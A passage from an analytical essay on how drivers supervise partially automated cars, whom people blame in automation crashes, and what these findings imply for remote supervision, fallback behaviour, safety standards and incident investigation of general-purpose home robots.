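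Owners who use these systems regularly don't necessarily have more accurate expectations. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users. Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free system, had the highest figure even though it tracks drivers with a camera and has a less suggestive name than Autopilot, so the name cannot be the whole explanation. The three groups also differed in age and sex, and people who want to do other things while driving may choose a hands-free car for that reason.

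### How drivers adapt to monitoring

Attention reminders change how drivers behave, but not always as the designers intended. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people new to partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent.

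Drivers looked away more and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of each reminder, because they had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. A manufacturer that counted only escalated warnings might conclude instead that drivers had become more attentive. The percentages are rough because there were only 14 drivers, one of whom accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, but the pattern matches the Williston car's record of many warnings and little torque. About half of the warnings went to drivers who already had at least one hand on the wheel, as the system required.

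In a second study, 29 people drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with its Pilot Assist system on than when driving by hand. The researchers split them into three groups by software version. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout. In earlier research, drivers' likelihood of appearing disengaged more than doubled over a month with Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Victor's drivers had only half an hour with the car, so the track study may understate how months of use affect attention.

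Better sensors should make it harder for drivers to satisfy a monitoring system without looking at the road. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* explains that its engineers test these systems by blocking the camera, obscuring the driver's face and, in hands-free systems, having the driver hold a foam block the size of a phone. The last test addresses part of the problem in Philadelphia, where Ford's camera system could misclassify a glance at a phone as a glance at the road. But no camera can measure whether a driver who sees a stopped car expects the automation to brake for it.

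Another approach is to let drivers steer a little without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners, who watched videos of a pickup and trailer weaving in the next lane. Owners of Ford and Nissan systems, which allow such steering, were 48 per cent less likely than Tesla and General Motors owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. This is consistent with NHTSA's concern that Autopilot discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. The survey is only weak evidence that the design caused the difference, because owners reported what they would do, not what they did, and had chosen their own cars. Most owners in both groups believed that their system allowed such steering, so any effect of the design may come more from habit than from knowledge of the system.

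### Seeing a hazard and taking over

Noticing a hazard and acting on it are separate steps, and automation may affect them differently. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds for *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. Each person drove through a town four times, by hand and with hands-free automation, both by day and by night. About once a minute they met a pedestrian or an oncoming car that either moved into their path or stopped short of it.

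Drivers looked at all but one of the hazards about equally early whether they were using automation or driving by hand. The exception was a pedestrian who approached from the left and stopped at the kerb, whom they noticed sooner with the automation on. But when a hazard entered the car's path, they reacted 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later with the automation on than when driving by hand, and a car at 30 mph travels roughly 9 to 14 metres in that time. Drivers using automation were also less likely to slow or steer for a pedestrian who might have stepped out but did not.

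The result complicates the explanation from the Volvo track, because the researchers had told the Leeds participants that the automation would not respond to any hazard. If the participants believed this, they were late even though they were not waiting for the car to act. They also had little chance to become complacent, since they faced a hazard every minute for nine minutes. Having their hands and feet away from the controls may account for some of the delay. The instructions may account for more, because participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible and might have waited until they were sure they needed to take over.

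On real roads, drivers may begin to take over before the automation switches off. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings from 364 drivers and analysed 6,206 in which the driver took over while keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6 per cent of takeovers made by braking or steering, the driver had started before the system disengaged. An investigator who treated the moment of disengagement as the driver's first reaction would therefore often conclude that the driver reacted later than they did.

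Danger can also increase for a moment after the driver takes control. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has three seconds. Of the 2,031 takeovers they found in which the gap was still closing at disengagement, 78.5 per cent had their shortest time to collision in the five seconds afterwards rather than the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Drivers tend to intervene when a situation is already deteriorating, and brakes take time to work, so this doesn't mean that taking over made things worse. The recordings also leave out drivers who never intervened.

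Some drivers say they are far from complacent. In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving described supervision as constant monitoring. One, who had experience monitoring aircraft systems, was "always looking for it to make a mistake". People may overstate their own vigilance, but complacency research would also predict vigilance while a system still surprises its users. If that explains these accounts, drivers could supervise less well as the software improves, and crashes would not fall as much as software errors.

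### Whom observers blame

The law holds the driver responsible for supervising a partly automated car, however hard that is. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary people agree by asking participants to rate blame for a pedestrian's death in imagined crashes. In most of these crashes, a main driver controlled the car while a second driver monitored it and could override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine. A machine driving under human supervision resembles Autopilot, while a human driving under machine supervision resembles Toyota's Guardian. For comparison, some participants read about a car with only one driver, human or machine.

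The experiments used two kinds of error. In a "missed intervention", the main driver stayed on a course that would kill the pedestrian and the monitor failed to swerve, so both made a mistake. In a "bad intervention", the main driver was on a safe course and the monitor swerved into the pedestrian. Participants rated each driver on a scale from 0 to 100. For the machine driver, some rated the car and others rated the company that made it.

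After a bad intervention, people mostly blamed whoever had swerved, human or machine. After a missed intervention, they blamed the human more in all five studies, but by very different amounts:

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 points |
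| 4 | 375 | Imitation news article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Imitation news article | 2.6 points |

This research supports the direction of the effect well but leaves its size uncertain. The national sample gives the best estimate for the American public, a gap of only 2.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 4.3). Participants blamed both the machine and the human heavily, giving them about 67 and 69 points respectively. The fourth and fifth studies used the same kind of article, which suggests that the gap shrank because the participants were different. The large effects in the first two studies came from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and their median age was in the early thirties.

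Removing the human made a bigger difference. In the second study, participants gave a fully automated car 76 points, compared with 60 for a machine with a human monitor and 49 for a machine monitoring a human. This suggests that a robotaxi company will find it harder to shift blame than the maker of a Level 2 car. Early news stories about the San Francisco dragging are consistent with this, because they blamed the driverless Cruise car for a collision that a human driver had started.

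The ratings may also give manufacturers a reason to make automatic braking too reluctant to intervene. In the first study, a machine that wrongly overrode a human and killed someone got more than 80 points, while a machine that failed to correct a human's mistake got 53. A company worried about blame might therefore prefer a system that misses some real hazards to one that sometimes acts without cause. Uber and Ford both gave safety reasons for avoiding false alarms. Concern about blame would favor the same choice, but these experiments don't show that it influenced either company.

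The experiments are weak evidence that investigators share the public's tendency, even though the Board's causal statements also usually begin with a person. The Board had physical evidence and calculated whether people had time to act, whereas Awad's participants read a few lines that made both mistakes clear. Those lines also left out company decisions like the ones the Board examined in Tempe. The results fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better as an account of how people respond to a short news story than of how investigators reach their findings.

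Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers and argued that federal safety rules might be needed instead. The Key Largo verdict partly fits that prediction, because the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver. If the experiments' ratings are converted into shares, a human monitoring a machine gets about 57 per cent of the blame in the first study and just over half in the national sample. The jury was harder on the driver than the participants were, but he had also been speeding and reaching for his phone. Despite assigning most of the fault to him, the jury also awarded punitive damages against Tesla.

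## What the findings imply for overseeing general-purpose robots

Like an automated car, a robot clearing a kitchen table has to detect the people around it, predict where they will go and decide when to stop. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) defines its title term as AI systems that learn and act in the physical world. General-purpose robots take open-ended instructions in homes, warehouses or streets instead of repeating one programmed task. A growing number run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. Some lessons from the car crashes apply to these robots almost directly, but others need substantial changes.

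### Robots at work and the people behind them

Makers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and more than 97 per cent came from Chinese companies, according to TechNode (2026). Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) estimates another 16,500 for the third quarter. It is less clear what these robots are doing. TechNode reports that over 70 per cent of the first-half shipments were for industrial and commercial uses, but Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that most of the machines are still in labs and showrooms. Both may be right if a showroom counts as a commercial use. The best-documented robots at work are in limited deployments at companies such as BMW and the logistics firm GXO. Some of the figures on them come from the companies that make or use the robots, according to Techstrong's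 *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026), which labels each figure's origin.

A home robot that seems to act by itself may have a remote human operator. The California company 1X opened orders for its $20,000 humanoid, NEO, in October 2025. When the Wall Street Journal tested it, every task needed a remote operator, DroneXL (2025) reported. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists "basic autonomy" and a Scheduled Expert Mode, in which an employee remotely supervises chores the robot has not learned. These employees wear virtual-reality headsets and work at times the owner chooses, and their sessions also help train the robot, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. A year after the launch, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as working under an operator's control. Some people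 operate robots only to train them, and may spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026).

Buyers may find it hard to tell how much a robot can do alone. In October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* checked ten videos from robot makers and found that five did not state whether the robot was acting by itself. The sample is tiny, but it raises the same concern as the name "Autopilot". There is still time to correct buyers' expectations of home robots, because humanoid household helpers may not be widely adopted in the near or medium term, according to the International Federation of Robotics paper *Humanoid Robots*.

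### Slowing down before the label is right

In Tempe, each time the car's software relabeled Elaine Herzberg, it discarded the evidence that she was moving. In Philadelphia, Ford's emergency braking needed the highest confidence score before it would act. Both crashes support the rule that a machine should slow down when something solid may cross its path, and work out what the object is afterwards.

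Caution is in one respect easier for a robot than for a car. Uber and Ford worried that needless braking would cause crashes, but a kitchen robot has no fast traffic behind it, so a false alarm usually just delays it by a few seconds. Too many false alarms could still make the robot useless, or lead its owner to turn off the cautious behavior.

Robots pose a harder problem because they must touch things to do their jobs. A car can treat nearly every solid object as something to avoid, but a robot has to grasp cups and push doors. Robots therefore need a narrower rule, such as touching only what they have positively identified as part of the task and treating everything else, including anything they cannot identify, as a possible person. Under that rule, failing to recognize a child would not be dangerous, but mislabeling the child as a cup still would be.

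### Taking away the cage

Industrial robots have traditionally worked behind fences, which protect people even if the robot's software doesn't detect them. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) says that it gets harder to prove humanoids are safe as they leave their cages. Uber's experience suggests asking whether any replacement for the fence would also protect people the software doesn't detect. The company switched off Volvo's emergency braking and removed the second operator, which left only one person, who was looking down, to catch the software's mistakes.

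Two established substitutes for a fence are speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops a robot as someone approaches, and power and force limiting, which caps how hard it can press or strike. Unlike monitoring, force limiting works even if the sensors miss the person, but limiting an arm's force does little if the whole robot falls over. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg and warns that after a serious failure such a machine could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

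Fences also fail, usually because somebody has to go inside. In 2018, a worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell, had the machines restarted and watched two full cycles. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area and the robot killed them (The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*). In 2019, a worker went into a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door, and the arm seriously injured the worker's abdomen (The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*). An interlock is a switch that normally stops a machine while its door is open. If this one worked that way, the design relied on a closed door as a sign that the cell was empty, much as Tesla's design relied on a hand on the wheel as a sign that the driver was paying attention.

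### A person as the last safeguard

Owners at home have no brake pedal and may be asleep or in another room, so they are in a worse position to supervise a robot than the drivers in the Volvo track experiments were to supervise a car. Prather and Keller add that a humanlike body encourages people to expect the robot to understand more than it does. A manufacturer that relied on owners to supervise would have a weaker safeguard than Tesla had.

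A remote operator who moves NEO's arms through a headset has less room for complacency than someone who only watches, because the robot does nothing unless the operator acts. That risk should grow as the robot improves and the same employee only monitors it, perhaps with several homes on the screen. A company could easily miss this because the operator would be intervening less often.

Poor remote supervision also occurs outside cars. In October 2026, the NTSB issued six recommendations about uncrewed vessels after finding that one operated by a US government agency had been hard to detect and "inadequately monitored".

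### Asking for help

In Austin, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus, asked a remote agent about it, and drove on after the agent answered wrongly. A robot that asks for help should show the helper what its sensors have detected, explain what it will do after each possible answer, and allow for the helper being wrong. Even good helpers will make many mistakes across a large fleet. If 10,000 robots each asked ten questions a day and the helpers were right 98 per cent of the time, the robots would receive 2,000 wrong answers a day.

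A robot can usually stand still, turn its head and send a better picture, whereas a car that hesitates may block traffic. But homes are private, and owners may reasonably want to blur faces or keep cameras out of bedrooms, which leaves the helper with less evidence. It therefore seems safer to limit what the helper's answers can permit. A helper might be allowed to tell a robot which cupboard to open, but not to overrule a sensor that detects something moving at the robot's feet.

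### After the robot has touched someone

The Cruise car in San Francisco pulled over with a woman underneath it after incorrectly estimating her position. A robot's correct response to a collision also depends on where the person is after the impact, which its sensors may be unable to detect.

A car can at least stop safely where it is. A robot that balances on two legs needs power to stay upright, so the usual emergency stop may bring it down on whoever pressed the button. Prather and Keller's study group sketched these levels of behaviour for an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

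| Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to every part at once |
| 1 | Brakes its joints to take the energy out of its movement |
| 2 | Curls up to take less space, regardless of what is around it |
| 3 | Looks around, then plans and makes a move to a safe position |
| 4 | Always moves so that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby |

Level 3 ranks above level 1, but the Cruise crash suggests that it could be worse than level 1 after contact. It has the robot move and rely on perception when a body may be too close for the cameras to capture. A robot touching a person might do better to hold still, keep its balance and call for help, unless it is pressing on them. Level 4 avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what the robot detects after the failure, though it is hard to see how a robot could lean away from everyone in a crowded room.

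In June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration. Engineers said it was working "as intended" (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). Herda asked who was to blame (2026, *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*). If the engineers are right, looking for a malfunction would be as fruitless as it was at Williston, where Tesla's systems also worked as designed. It would be more useful to ask why the robot was able to kick with a child in reach.

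### Detecting when the sensors are blocked

Robots, like Teslas on Full Self-Driving, must distinguish an empty scene from a blocked view. Steam or a greasy fingerprint could obscure a lens, and a laundry basket may block the view of the floor for the robot carrying it.

A Level 2 car can warn its driver, although often too late, but a home robot may have nobody to warn. It therefore has to change its own behaviour by slowing down, putting its load on the floor or refusing the task. It can also check its sensors more easily than a car can, for example by looking at its own hand.

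### A crawling child in the kitchen

An invented example shows how these lessons interact. A humanoid is carrying a tray across a kitchen at 0.8 metres a second. A child 1.2 metres to one side is crawling towards the robot's path at 0.4 metres a second, so they will meet in three seconds, 2.4 metres ahead of the robot's current position. The software's label for the child changes every half second, from "pet" to "laundry" to "unknown" and back. A remote helper is on call.

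Suppose the software works like Uber's in 2018 and discards an object's tracking history each time it changes the label. It never has more than half a second, or 20 centimetres, of the child's movement to judge from. It treats the child as an obstacle only once the child is within 30 centimetres of the robot's line. That happens after 2.25 seconds, when the robot is 60 centimetres away. If the robot takes half a second to react and slows at 1 metre per second squared to keep its balance, it needs 72 centimetres to stop, so it hits the child at about 0.5 metres a second.

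If the robot keeps the history instead, after one second it has tracked something moving 40 centimetres towards its path. It begins to stop from 1.6 metres away and has almost 90 centimetres to spare, even though it still hasn't labelled the object correctly.

A remote helper can't prevent the collision if the robot keeps walking while it waits for an answer. Cruise's remote staff took about five seconds to connect, and the robot has only three before the collision, so it must stop before it asks for help. It should ask "Is the floor clear as far as the table?", which is closer to what it needs to know than "Is this a pet?" and less likely to get a quick yes. It should treat silence or doubt as a no.

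A robot that bumps into a child at 0.5 metres a second carries only about 8 joules of kinetic energy. But if it trips over the child and its centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 520 joules, some 65 times as much, although not all of that would reach the child. The robot's weight and balance are therefore more dangerous than its speed. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms and has a soft covering, which should reduce the danger considerably.

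1X's early rules also excluded households with young children, according to the news aggregator Particle News. This limit is sensible, but it applies to the customer, and the robot does not enforce it. A visiting grandchild would put the robot outside its design conditions without anyone changing a setting, as a side road put Autopilot outside its own.

### Where the comparison with cars weakens

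Crash investigators can judge a vehicle's behavior against lane lines, speed limits and right-of-way rules, none of which exist in a kitchen. Someone investigating a robot accident there could in principle still ask what an attentive person would have done, but people have no agreed standard for, for example, how fast to carry a tray past a baby.

The operational design domain is also harder to define for a general-purpose robot. Under the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, as Perlo and colleagues quote it, a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". That rule is clear for a robot arm. For a robot sold to do whatever its owner asks, the maker could either define the task so broadly that it sets no real limit, or define it narrowly and give up much of what makes the robot worth buying. A company might also argue, as Tesla did about roads, that the user decides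 where the machine is suitable.

Low speed helps in some ways, because a robot can often stop within a step. But people are much closer to robots than to cars, and the likely injuries are crushing, falls and burns. Stopping distances explain much about the vehicle crashes but would explain fewer of these injuries.

The biggest difference for an investigator may be the evidence. The NTSB could follow the mistakes of Uber's software almost step by step because the software stored the labels and predicted paths it produced. A model that turns images directly into movements may never produce a label. Investigators would need the images, the instruction, the motor commands and the exact version of the model to replay the event. Perlo and colleagues find the current duties to keep such records unclear. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year,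 while the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires at least six months. They call this contradictory, although a company that kept the data for a year would satisfy both. The greater weakness is that keeping data for either period doesn't help if nobody has specified what the robot should record.

### Safety standards for factories and homes

The best-developed safety standards cover factories. ISO 10218-1 (International Organization for Standardization, 2025), the main standard for industrial robots, assumes a workplace that is closed to the public and where everyone is a working adult. It does not cover household products or service robots that the public can approach. The 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements and a test of the maximum force a robot arm can exert. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, meaning the robot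 with its task and surroundings, can be shown to be safe for working beside people. This idea is useful for general-purpose robots but hard to apply to them, because every new instruction from the owner creates a new application.

Balancing robots needed their own standard because, according to ISO's proposal for it, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around and the standard for service robots does not apply in industry. ISO now has a committee draft, ISO 25785-1, for legged and other self-balancing robots, but it covers only industrial sites. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's control, so a robot that switches between autonomy and a remote operator might be covered for only part of its shift. Crashes can happen during such a switch, so it would be better if the standard covered both modes and the handover.

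The relevant standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, which covers service robots. It dates from 2014, and ISO (2024) has circulated a revision that was still unpublished in spring 2026. A separate ISO working draft would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, and it notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

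The Machinery Regulation reaches further than these standards because it is law and covers many kinds of robot sold in the EU. It deals with emergency stops and the risk of trapping someone, among other things, and outside bodies test whether machines comply. Perlo and colleagues doubt that laboratories used to testing materials and locks can evaluate a robot that learns. They want governments to require safety evaluations and certification before such robots go on public sale. Certification would force makers to provide evidence early, but no test can cover every home, and an update may change the robot after it has passed. The record of automated cars suggests that certification would also need something like a recall system.

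*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) argues that slow rule-making is the main danger. It cites a standards system for humanoids that a Chinese government committee released in February 2026. Since Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoids now shipping, those standards may influence their design more than an American or European rule would.

### Who would investigate

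No American body does for robots what the NTSB does for transportation. Congress has made the Board responsible for investigating accidents in aviation, rail, transit, highways, shipping, pipelines and commercial space, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, and a robot in a kitchen falls under none of these. Workplace and consumer-safety regulators can investigate an injury, but they would partly be judging their own rules.

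Under the AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk system investigates its own serious incidents. According to the law firm Freshfields, it must normally report them within 15 days, or ten if somebody has died, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that affects later inquiries. The limit on alterations is valuable because a routine software update could otherwise erase evidence of the fault. But the Cruise case shows the weakness of relying on a company's own account. It's also unclear when an incident counts as serious, which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* identifies as a problem at the first step of the procedure. If a robot knocks a child over without injuring them, the incident might never be recorded, although regulators need that kind of warning.

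Several proposals borrow from aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that operators, regulators and investigators should be kept separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. It draws on a proposal to separate reporting from legal liability, so that companies have less to fear from telling the truth. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) compares its scheme with NTSB investigations and would give a government agency extensive access to the AI system involved. Both papers are about AI in general, and the second focuses on national security, but an investigator of robot incidents would need the same independence and access.

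One objection to relying on investigators is that they arrive after the harm. A writer in Gizmodo suggested a joint group, modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which companies, regulators and academics would pool data to look for dangers in advance. Users could send it reports by pressing a button. The group could find patterns that no single company would notice, but it would depend on companies sharing embarrassing data, and Waymo and its competitors would not tell a senator how often their cars request help. Aviation has both an investigative body and a joint safety group, so there is no need to choose between them.

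Robot accidents may also be too varied to teach investigators much. The Williston and Delray Beach crashes were nearly the same, whereas a kick at a show and a fall in a care home may have little in common. This matters less if many robots run on the same model, because one fault could then cause injuries that look unrelated. A more serious problem is that a robot's software may change many times during an investigation as long as the NTSB's. An investigator could publish the facts within weeks and leave the cause for later, as the Board did with its preliminary reports on Waymo.

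Separating reports from liability could also hurt victims if it kept evidence from them. The Board's arrangement is a reasonable compromise, since litigants may use its factual reports but not its conclusions.

A full-sized agency would be hard to justify while so few robots are in homes. Requiring companies to report injuries and near misses would cost much less. Companies should also have to report how many hours their robots spend near people, so that incident rates can be calculated. NHTSA's crash counts can't be converted to rates because they lack mileage.
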